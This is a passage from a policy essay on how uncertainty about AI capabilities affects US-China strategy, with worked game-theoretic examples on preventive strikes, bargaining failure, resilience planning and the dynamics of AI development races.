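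For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the formula gives a figure about 4.5 times smaller. That doesn't make any radar faster, because such formulas leave out constant factors, which can be enormous. Cook (2026) writes in *Faster Fourier Transform* that the old method has been surpassed "in some VERY theoretical sense".

A related result, a proposed faster way to multiply large whole numbers, surprised experts more. The best method known before it took on the order of n log n steps for numbers of n binary digits. Harvey (2026), who helped to find that method, writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that most specialists thought nobody could improve on it, whereas most of OpenAI's other results were at least expected to be true. Experts had also been too optimistic about multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers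 that AI software relies on. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent for this task would turn out to be 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4, so the task is harder than they thought.

Mathematicians had considered all these possibilities and dismissed some of them, as Rutherford dismissed atomic power, so their mistakes were about known unknowns. The results are still a warning to any government whose security depends on a problem being as hard as experts believe. In October OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that some problems are too hard to solve quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis.

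Another result comes closer to real unawareness, because OpenAI may not have noticed it. As a step in its argument, OpenAI's paper on matrices also proved that the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for duplicates must grow faster than the list. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that experts had sought a result of this kind for decades and that researchers outside the company spotted it. One of them, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, thinks it may matter more than the main theorem. He says it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed it before publication, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. A military laboratory could likewise hold an important discovery without realising it.

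Some discoveries may already be secret. Aaronson writes that several reliable sources have made him virtually certain that AI companies hold at least one unpublished "bombshell" in cryptography, though he hasn't seen the details. A government that reads this knows its codes may be at risk, but it can't tell which ones.

### Three rules for choosing

A state that fears that its rival's AI project will overtake it can strike the project, race to stay ahead, or build resilience by preparing to absorb shocks and recover from them. A strike could involve cyberattacks on the rival's AI data centres or physical attacks on its computers and power supply, according to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

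Pruet and colleagues use two limiting cases to analyse such a choice. If AI improves gradually, a state that is behind loses by attacking. If it improves abruptly and the leader gains a decisive advantage, the state that is behind has a stronger reason to attack. The table gives an invented score for each choice in both cases, with another column for everything the state hasn't thought of. Higher scores are better.

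| Choice | Gradual progress | Abrupt breakthrough | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Race | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Build resilience | 70 | 30 | 50 |

The scores in the last column are guesses about how well each choice copes with surprise. A strike scores 0 because the state can't undo it if the rival retaliates in an unforeseen way.

To calculate an option's expected utility, the state multiplies its score in each case by the probability of that case and adds the results. If the probabilities are 70, 20 and 10 per cent, racing scores 69, resilience 60 and striking 38, so the state should race. But no evidence supports the 10 per cent figure for "something else". If the state raised it above about 31 per cent and kept the ratio between the other two probabilities the same, resilience would score highest.

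Maxmin, or worst-case reasoning, needs no probabilities. The state finds the worst score for each choice and picks the choice whose worst score is highest. If it considers only gradual progress and an abrupt breakthrough, the worst scores are 40 for striking, 20 for racing and 30 for resilience, so it should strike. Adding the catch-all column lowers the worst score for striking to 0. Under the same rule, the state should now choose resilience, and striking ranks last, though only the list of disasters has changed.

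Minimax regret compares each score with the best score available in that case. Under gradual progress, for example, a state that strikes gets 40 when it could have had 90, a regret of 50. The largest regret is 50 for striking, 30 for racing and 20 for resilience. This rule favours resilience because its largest regret is the smallest of the three, with or without the catch-all column.

That stability is partly luck. Suppose someone adds a breakthrough that backups can't withstand but that a state with equally strong AI could partly counter, and scores striking at 50, racing at 25 and resilience at 10. Both worst-case reasoning and minimax regret would now recommend racing, so whoever chooses the list of cases can change the answer without changing the rule.

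### Do unknown unknowns justify anything?

A sceptic can object that the subject is therefore useless for policy. One adviser can argue for striking now because the rival may be about to discover something unimaginable, while another argues for holding back because a strike may provoke something unimaginable. Neither can give a probability or any evidence, and a third adviser can use the same reasoning to ask for a bigger budget.

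The objection works against any argument that moves from an unimagined danger to a specific countermeasure. If planners can't describe a weapon, they can't design a defence against it, and they have no reason to think that bombing a particular building will prevent it. But they can prefer reversible choices and measures that help against many dangers. Spare equipment, independent means of communication and an ability to change plans quickly would be useful after a cyberattack, an earthquake or something nobody has imagined. RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) that governments should make this kind of resilience the central goal of AI policy because experts disagree so widely about what AI will do.

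Generous and colleagues apply similar reasoning to weapons. They doubt that the United States could repair every weakness AI finds in its nuclear forces, since even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. They would rather prepare many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They admit that this could start an arms race. Resilience can therefore frighten a rival too, and a state can't tell from the general argument for resilience how much to spend on it.

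In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) turn the idea into a plan for the United States during the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or beat people at a wide range of tasks. They want the country to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing military AI. Their priority is to avoid a disaster, such as a ruinous war with China, and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down. In a September interview, RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare the task to steering a boat through unmapped rapids, where a route that looked safe may have a boulder around the next bend.

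The name comes from nuclear strategy, in which a country that could ride out an attack didn't have to respond at once. In the 1950s each superpower feared that a surprise attack would disarm it. By the late 1960s both had forces that could survive one, so their leaders could wait in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller want AI policy to give leaders time in the same way. Time is especially valuable against unknown unknowns, because a state that waits may discover some of what it had missed while it can still decide not to attack.

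The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring. The superpowers knew what they had to survive, and engineers could work out how much blast a missile silo would withstand. But a state cannot test its AI industry or army against a weapon nobody has conceived of. The part of Rideout about an adversary's military AI also depends on knowing roughly what that AI can do.

How well resilience works also depends on how quickly AI develops. Frelinger expects progress to be uneven and the transition to last longer than some people imagine, which would give a resilient state time to adapt. If a rival could turn a breakthrough into dominance within weeks, the state would have little time to recover, and the table's score of 30 for resilience would be too generous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between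 the rivals. That might reduce the danger of a sudden attack, but it needs Beijing's cooperation. Washington could begin to protect its own data centres and power supplies without it.

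## Does uncertainty about a rival's AI make war more likely?

A government that can't tell how strong its rival is might gamble on a fight or hold back because it could lose. Models in political science that treat war as a failed negotiation suggest that ignorance shared by both sides is much less dangerous than a secret kept by one side.

### Why states fight wars that cost both of them

War destroys lives and money that a settlement would save, so there should usually be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why states sometimes fail to reach one. The first is private information, which leaves a state unsure what its rival would accept. The second is commitment problems, in which a state can't trust its rival to keep a bargain later.

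Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as control of a stretch of sea, and each would suffer losses worth 0.1 in a war, whoever won. If A would win with probability 0.4, it expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting, and B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.3 and 0.5 would therefore leave both at least as well off as war would. Whatever A's chance of winning, the range of acceptable deals is 0.2 wide, which equals the two states' combined losses from war.

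Now suppose only A knows how good its AI system is. A would win a war with probability 0.4 if the system is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. With a weak system, A would accept 0.3, but with a strong one it would fight rather than accept less than 0.6. B can make one final offer.

| B's offer to A | If A is weak | If A is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A accepts and B keeps 0.7 | A fights and B expects 0.2 |
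| 0.6 | A accepts and B keeps 0.4 | A accepts and B keeps 0.4 |

If B thinks A is weak with probability q, the low offer gives it 0.7q + 0.2(1 − q) on average. That is better than a certain 0.4 whenever q is above 0.40. If B thinks the odds are even, it makes the low offer, and half the time the result is war. B accepts this risk, even though it has judged the odds correctly, because the low offer gives it more on average.

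Greater uncertainty about A's system can make B more willing to risk war. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.3 with a weak system and 0.8 with a strong one. A would then accept 0.2 if weak and 0.7 if strong, and B makes the low offer whenever q, the probability it assigns to A being weak, is above about 0.29. If q is 0.35, B would have made the high offer in the first case, where the gap between weak and strong was smaller. Here it makes the low offer, which a strong A rejects, so the chance of war is 65 per cent. If q is 0.5, the wider gap doesn't change the risk of war, because B makes the low offer in both cases.

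If A is strong, it would like to tell B so, but B has no reason to believe it, since a weak A would say the same thing to get a better offer. A could prove its strength instead, but with AI the proof may reduce that strength. If A's advantage is a new way of breaking into B's networks, demonstrating the method lets B's engineers block it.

### When neither side knows

The result changes if A doesn't know how good its own system is either. Suppose both sides think A's system is equally likely to be weak or strong. A's average chance of winning is then 0.55, so A expects 0.45 from a war and B expects 0.35. Both would prefer any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.65 to fighting. The wider spread, from 0.3 to 0.8, has the same average and so allows the same range of deals. If leaders dislike risk, this shared uncertainty makes war even less attractive to both of them.

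*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* applies similar reasoning to AI. Uncertainty about AI's development and military uses will probably last, which makes any bid for global dominance risky and gives rivals a reason to cooperate. This is a good argument as long as both sides recognise the uncertainty and judge it similarly.

Rival states may find no deal that both prefer to war if they are too optimistic about winning. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, B thinks its own chance is 0.6, and each expects to lose a tenth of the value of what they dispute by fighting over it. A will accept no less than 0.6 of that value, and B will concede no more than 0.5, so no deal is possible. With losses of this size, that is true whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.2.

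Fearon doubted that fully rational leaders with the same information could disagree about their chances in a war. Leaders won't have the same information about AI, though, and the evidence they do share is easy to read in different ways. Rendall and colleagues expect different parties to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, so two states could go to war, each thinking it had a good chance of winning. They point out that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. In a crisis, leaders would also have to interpret large amounts of AI-generated data under time pressure, and outsiders could add false information.

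Unawareness can make both sides optimistic even if neither reasons badly. Two states could both be willing to fight, for the same reason that the owner and the buyer in Heifetz and colleagues' example were both glad to trade. Suppose A has found a way to corrupt B's targeting data, B has found a way to jam A's drones, and neither has ever imagined the other's method. Each expects to win, and neither treats the other's confidence as a warning because it can't think of a good reason for it. In Fearon's model, by contrast, B at least knows that A may be strong and can choose to concede more to reduce the risk of war.

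Shared ignorance also seldom ends for both sides at once. Suppose A and B have agreed on a split that gives A 0.55, then A tests its new system in private and finds it is strong. A would now rather fight than accept less than 0.6. B hasn't seen the test and can't tell whether A's demand for more is a bluff. If B still thinks the odds are even, it will offer 0.3 and A will go to war. Developers have repeatedly discovered new abilities in their own models, so a peace that depends on both sides being equally ignorant could break down without anyone building or deploying anything new.

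### Fear of what the rival will become

War can also start when neither state has secrets. Suppose A and B both know that A's chance of winning a war is 0.4 today and that AI will raise it to 0.8 next year. They also know that a war would lose each of them the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize they are disputing. B now holds 0.6 of the prize. If B waits, A will demand at least 0.7 next year, which leaves B with at most 0.3. If B fights now, it can expect 0.5. A would promise to leave B its 0.6 permanently, because a war today would leave A worse off too. But A will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong, so B attacks first. This is called a preventive war, and better intelligence would not have stopped it.

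Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways the United States could make such a promise believable. In the example, A gains 0.3 by breaking its word, so B will trust the promise only if A would lose more than that by breaking it. Governments often stake their reputation on a public commitment, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough here, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country gained by it. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have less to fear from them.

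Patell and Guest raise a second difficulty, which they call the type shift problem. A government that sincerely intends to show restraint may lose office, or its members may change their minds once dominance is within reach. Beijing would therefore have to judge how a future American government would behave with far more power than any government has ever had.

Uncertainty makes this problem easier to manage. In the example, B loses 0.3 if A becomes strong and 0.1 if it fights a preventive war, so B should attack only if it thinks A's rise is more than one-third likely. Patell and Guest list three things an adversary of the United States might doubt: whether AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If Beijing put the probability of each at 50 per cent, given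 the ones before it, the combined probability would be 12.5 per cent, well below the threshold. At 80 per cent for each, it would be 51 per cent, and B would attack.

An adversary might also expect to catch up eventually, so it would need to trust the promise only until then. Doubts about what AI can do thus reduce the pressure for preventive war among leaders who already expect a large shift in power. They can increase it among leaders who hadn't thought about the danger, since those leaders may not accept even a small chance of subjugation.

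### Strikes on suspicion

So far we have assumed that A's AI improves on a schedule that nobody can change. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts in power result from military investments. States choose whether to make these investments, so a rival can try to influence the choice.

Suppose A must decide whether to start a programme that would make it strong, and B can see everything A does. If A starts the programme, B will fight, because B would lose 0.3 from the programme and only 0.1 from a war. A can expect 0.3 from that war but keeps 0.4 if it doesn't start the programme, so it doesn't start, and there is no war. Debs and Monteiro conclude that peace prevails when such investments are perfectly transparent.

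If A can build in secret, it may be tempted to finish the programme before B finds out. B knows this, so it may attack without proof. If a strike lowers B's payoff by 0.1 but prevents a loss of 0.3 when the programme exists, striking is worthwhile once B puts the probability of a programme above one third. If B strikes at that threshold and its estimates are accurate on average, two out of three strikes will hit a state that has no programme.

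A can't easily remove B's suspicion by behaving well. If A never built in secret, B could stop worrying, but then A could safely start building in secret. B knows this, so it never becomes fully confident that A isn't doing so.

Better weapons can lead to more mistaken strikes. If a strike has only an even chance of destroying the programme, it saves B 0.15 on average when the programme exists. B therefore waits until it sees a two-thirds chance that the programme exists, and only one strike in three hits an innocent state. In Debs and Monteiro's fuller model, too, more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that aren't arming.

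### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro test their theory on the American-led invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified largely by claiming that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear agency reported no evidence that the country had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators afterwards found neither stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction nor an active nuclear programme.

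The theory explains how a powerful state could attack a much weaker one on ambiguous evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders thought that a hidden Iraqi weapon might do enormous harm, and they expected a war to be short and to do the United States fairly little harm. A government that expects a hidden programme to do it ten times as much harm as a war will attack even if it thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the programme exists. Iraq also had a poor record with inspectors, so a few months of clean inspections were not enough to bring American suspicion below such a low threshold.

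Mistakes by leaders explain the war at least as well. The political scientist David Lake had already studied the war in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) when he responded to the argument Debs and Monteiro presented on the blog The Duck of Minerva. He had concluded that bargaining models explain only part of the war. He attributed the most important errors much more to biased thinking on both sides than to deliberate deception by an opponent. He also criticises the models for leaving out the cost of governing a country after victory.

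Both of Lake's points matter in the simplified case. If the war's cost had been 0.3 instead of 0.1, no level of suspicion would have justified it. American officials also said they were sure about the weapons, whereas the simplified case has them acting on a one-in-ten chance. Debs and Monteiro can explain why a careful government might have invaded, but the government that did invade seems to have been overconfident about both the weapons and the cost of the war.

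### How AI differs from a hidden weapons programme

The largest data centres are hard to hide, which in one respect makes AI easier to watch than Iraq's suspected weapons were. But Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case requires B to see the arming itself, and a satellite image of A's data centre can't show whether the machines inside are serving customers or developing weapons. A rival would have grounds to suspect every country with a large AI industry, including those with no military project.

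The threat of a strike may also fail to deter construction that everyone can see. A state can cancel a weapons programme without much harm to its economy, but stopping AI development would also mean giving up commercial growth. In the example, A would lose only 0.1 if B attacked. If A would lose more than that by stopping, it will keep building even though it expects an attack.

An innocent state would also find it hard to clear itself of suspicion. Iraq could in principle have shown that it had no secret weapons programme by opening every building and accounting for every old shell. But even with full access to an American or Chinese AI laboratory, inspectors couldn't establish that its next model would be harmless, because the laboratory's own researchers don't know what the model will be able to do.

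However, a strike on an AI programme would probably be less effective than one on a weapons factory. A country can keep copies of its models in many places, and its researchers would survive the loss of a data centre. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. If a strike had only a one-in-five chance of stopping the programme, it would reduce B's expected loss by at most 0.06 but cause a loss of 0.1, so B would not strike even if it were certain that the programme existed. States may still threaten sabotage as a standing policy, which raises the separate question of how much a limited attack could achieve.

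### Beliefs matter more than facts

All the probabilities in these examples are beliefs, and leaders act on them whether or not they are true. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe and expect about AI. A state that fears a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it might attack to prevent this, even if no AI could ever provide that ability.

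Mueller sorts the ways to avert such an attack into three groups. A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer reassurance and rewards that make peace more attractive. Each approach aims to change a different belief of the attacker's. The threat of retaliation is weak against covert attacks, because a state that can't tell who sabotaged its data centre doesn't know whom to punish.

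States can also be wrong about who controls a technology. Patell and Guest cite a study by Xiao (2025) of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials still think this way, they may respond to a commercial product from OpenAI or Anthropic as they would to a new weapon, and an American president's assurance that the government has no such project would do little to reassure them.

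Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, writing in the RAND collection, disagree about when these fears would be most dangerous. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger, and warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

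Both could be right, because they address different causes of war. If AGI arrives sooner, states have less time to misjudge each other's secret systems. But power also shifts more abruptly, which makes any promise of restraint harder to trust. Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency. Without it, a faster race would worsen the commitment problem, and states would still have private information about their own AI.

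### Who would attack, and what simulations add

Writers on this subject usually imagine an attack by the state that is behind. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider an attack by the leader. They set out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war, apply them to AGI in three scenarios, and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one.

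The bargaining model suggests why the leader might be more dangerous. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works and can use its AI in the war. Suppose it therefore expects to lose only 0.05 from a war, while the state that is behind expects to lose 0.2. If each stands to lose 0.3 from the other's progress, the leader would attack once it thought that progress was one-sixth likely, whereas the follower would wait until it was two-thirds likely. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why evidence that a rival lags far behind shouldn't completely reassure either side.

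Nobody has observed a preventive war over AI, so researchers also use games to study how people might decide whether to start one. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments such as those of the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that teams that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

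RAND designed a newer game, Breakwater, to study attacks on a rival's AI industry. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says the game is meant to show when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they will take, and which factors stabilise the competition. Timelines matter because a player who expects AGI in ten years can wait for better evidence, while one who expects it in six months may think this is the last chance to act. RAND published the paper in April, after early plays of the game, and presents its findings as initial observations and hypotheses.

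Such games are useful for finding routes to war that planners have missed, but they are poor evidence of how likely war is. In Intelligence Rising, the players know the game is about transformative AI, so they have less reason to dismiss the danger than a real cabinet would. They also don't have to live with the consequences of an attack. Both factors probably make players more willing to use force than real leaders would be.

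### Why such a war is probably unlikely

The examples so far have assumed that war does little damage. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an attack on either's data centres could lead to losses far greater than the value of the prize. Suppose B would lose ten times the value of the prize in a nuclear war, and a strike had a 5 per cent chance of causing one. That risk would add 0.5 to B's expected loss from striking, which is more than the 0.3 B would lose by letting A's programme continue. In a 2025 paper, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to free a state from this danger.

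Leaders may also not believe in the threat. Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence is still only theoretical and that policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, such as running a data centre. This disbelief makes a preventive attack less likely, though it could also lead governments to ignore the risk of losing control of AI.

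Even leaders who took the threat seriously might not know when to attack. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American aircraft photographed missile sites that would soon be ready for use, so President Kennedy knew what he was trying to stop and roughly how long he had. AI improves with each new model, and nobody can identify the model that would give a state dominance. An unsure leader can wait for the next test result, which is easier to defend to colleagues than starting a war, but by the time the evidence was clear, it might be too late to attack.

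A lead in AI may also be worth less in war than people expect. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that first-mover advantages are easy to overstate, because opposing armies adapt and AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories between great powers hard to achieve. This argument reduces the pressure to attack only to the extent that policymakers accept it.

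Each of these restraints could fail. If a government thinks its country's survival is at stake, waiting may seem as bad as a nuclear war. Patell and Guest accept that an adversary could reason this way, and Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's best systems were evidently in an intelligence explosion, because leaders would then overcome the disbelief and know when to act. Some analysts already discuss such attacks openly. Jacob Stokes, an American specialist on China, has written that in some circumstances Washington should consider strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China develops one.

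AI may be more likely to contribute to a war over something else. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, when it was already at war with the United States. Taiwan is the clearest case for Washington and Beijing, because they already disagree over its status and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Even leaders who didn't believe in superintelligence could miscalculate in such a crisis if they misjudged what the other side's AI could already do to ships, satellites and computer networks.

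## Does not knowing who is ahead speed up the race or slow it down?

States that never go to war over AI can still harm themselves by racing, each developing it faster than it thinks safe because it fears losing to the other. A state that can't tell who is ahead might cut corners on safety in case it is behind, or it might decide that the risk isn't worth taking. Economists and political scientists have modelled this choice and reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they assume different kinds of ignorance.

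### When ignorance is safest

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

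A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e measures enmity. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. Either no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, or each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

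| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, because no team can find out that it is weak or that the race is close. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks if they are weak. When everyone knows everything, the leader takes large risks if the runner-up is close behind. When e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader sets its safety at 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

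The safest column in the table describes shared ignorance, in which the teams don't know even their own strength. The result therefore doesn't directly support keeping progress secret from rivals, though people sometimes cite it for that purpose. A government that knows its own AI well but can't see its rival's is in the middle column, which is safer than full knowledge in two rows and more dangerous in one. Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more about their own models, though the models still often surprise them.

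### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) assumes instead that a lead only improves a state's chance of winning. It finds that public knowledge of everyone's capability is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads nearly always decide the race. If luck plays a larger part, public knowledge is often safer.

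A state that learns it is far ahead or far behind gains little by cutting corners. Only states that learn they are nearly level have a strong reason to take more risks. A weak state that doesn't know how far behind it is may keep taking risks in the hope that the race is close.

Emery and colleagues also modeled a race in which the loser's AI can cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, because the state that is behind usually takes less care and because each side is tempted to leave safety to the other.

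Whether greater openness would slow an AI race depends partly on how much a small lead is worth. It seems to be worth fairly little now, because new models overtake each other within weeks. If self-improvement could turn a lead of a few weeks into lasting dominance, two states that discovered they were level would have much more reason to cut corners.

Emery and colleagues use the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb, as an example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more time for calculations and tests. They argue that the government favoured speed partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so better news about the rival didn't automatically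 make the project more careful.

### Doubts about the rival and doubts about winning

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when two countries would agree to go slowly. In their model, the country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, the added risk of catastrophe lowers both payoffs by c. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first.

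A country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning. If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is less than c, the game is a coordination game, in which each country prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do.

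If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, accelerating alone is worth 24, so mutual restraint is possible when c is above 24. But restraint is the better choice for a country only if it puts the probability that its rival will hold back above 24/c. It must be more than 80 per cent confident if c is 30, and more than 40 per cent confident if c is 60.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge the risks in the same way, and they leave private information to future work. Still, their payoffs show how ignorance can either speed up the race or slow it down. A government that can't see what its rival is doing will seldom have the 80 per cent confidence in the rival's restraint that it needs to hold back, so it will accelerate. But if a government doubts that accelerating would win the race, it should put x closer to one half, which makes accelerating less attractive.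 If x is 0.4, accelerating alone is worth only 8, and when c is 30, the country needs to be only 27 per cent confident in its rival's restraint to hold back.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar model to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either pauses or races, and a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the states are equally capable and losing is worth nothing, the paper's formulas imply that each would join a pause if the catastrophe were at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win was good. Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers that threshold to about 0.8.

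Roussel and colleagues describe this number as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. But in their equations one of the two states always wins, so the number measures how much luck affects the outcome. Their result therefore supports the point that racing is less attractive when it does less to improve a state's chances of winning.

They conjecture, following Armstrong and colleagues, that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium stable in more cases, but they don't model it. Their own equations support the conjecture if neither side is biased. Suppose one of two states would win nine times in ten if both paused. If both know which one it is, the weaker state will join the pause only if the catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. If neither knows, and each thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, both will join if the catastrophe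 is more than about 0.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

The benefit disappears if each state thinks it is behind. Both will then refuse to pause unless the figure is at least 3.7, even if they are equal and would have paused at 1.6 had they known that. This seems closer to the present situation, since Qian found that many people in Washington suspect that China has a hidden advantage.

### How quickly would a rival notice restraint?

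A state that slows down also needs its rival to notice, or the rival has no reason to slow down in return. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms advancing a dangerous technology. They think the model may also apply to the United States and China. The risk of a disaster that ruins both firms depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, the race always ends by a definite point, because each knows the other will respond if it stops.

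If each firm is slow enough to learn what the other is doing, both may race until disaster strikes. A firm that stopped alone would fall behind while its rival, which hadn't noticed, kept adding to the danger. Safer outcomes are still possible in the model, but not guaranteed.

Faster monitoring can also make things worse if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop. When firms can detect a stop quickly, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. In one example, each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If one unit of time in the model is a year, the firms can still agree to stop together when detecting a stop takes more than about 28 months on average. With faster detection, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so they can no longer agree to stop together. Stopping first is worthwhile only once the average delay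 is below about seven months.

This effect depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. In a second paper from September, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms can slow down and speed up again, and disaster threatens only when capabilities get ahead of safety research. Each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys the new model. A firm that secretly breaks an agreement to keep to the safe speed gains a lead before its rival can respond. If the safe speed is half the maximum and progress stays hidden for four months, the lead equals two months of work at full speed.

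The delay before progress becomes visible matters only when the risk is intermediate. When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace even with a very short delay, and when it is high, they can sustain one however long the delay is. In between, they can do so only if the delay is short enough. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see internal models, but it assumes that each firm eventually reveals everything, and a military laboratory might never deploy its best model where a rival could see it.

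### Does a worse catastrophe restrain the racers?

In the RAND and moratorium models, states become more willing to hold back as the possible disaster gets worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that this restraint fails once a race is under way, because a state that waits will suffer the same disaster if its rival deploys an unsafe AGI.

Suppose an AGI is worth 60 to the first state to deploy it, costs 10 to deploy, and is equally likely to work or to cause a disaster that does 100 in damage to each state. Deploying it has an expected value of 30 − 50 − 10 = −30. But a state that expects its rival to deploy would get −50 on average by waiting, so it deploys first. If the disaster did 1,000 in damage, the expected values would be −480 for deploying and −500 for waiting, so deploying would still be better by 20. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for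 the range of values in which states deploy despite an expected loss. This range widens as the disaster gets worse.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that if one state waits, the other is certain to deploy an AGI that is just as dangerous. If there were only a 50 per cent chance of that, the expected loss from waiting would be 25 in the first example, so the state would wait. It should deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to deploy. If the loss from the disaster were 1,000, the threshold would be 96 per cent. So the size of the disaster does restrain a state that has even modest doubts about its rival's plans.

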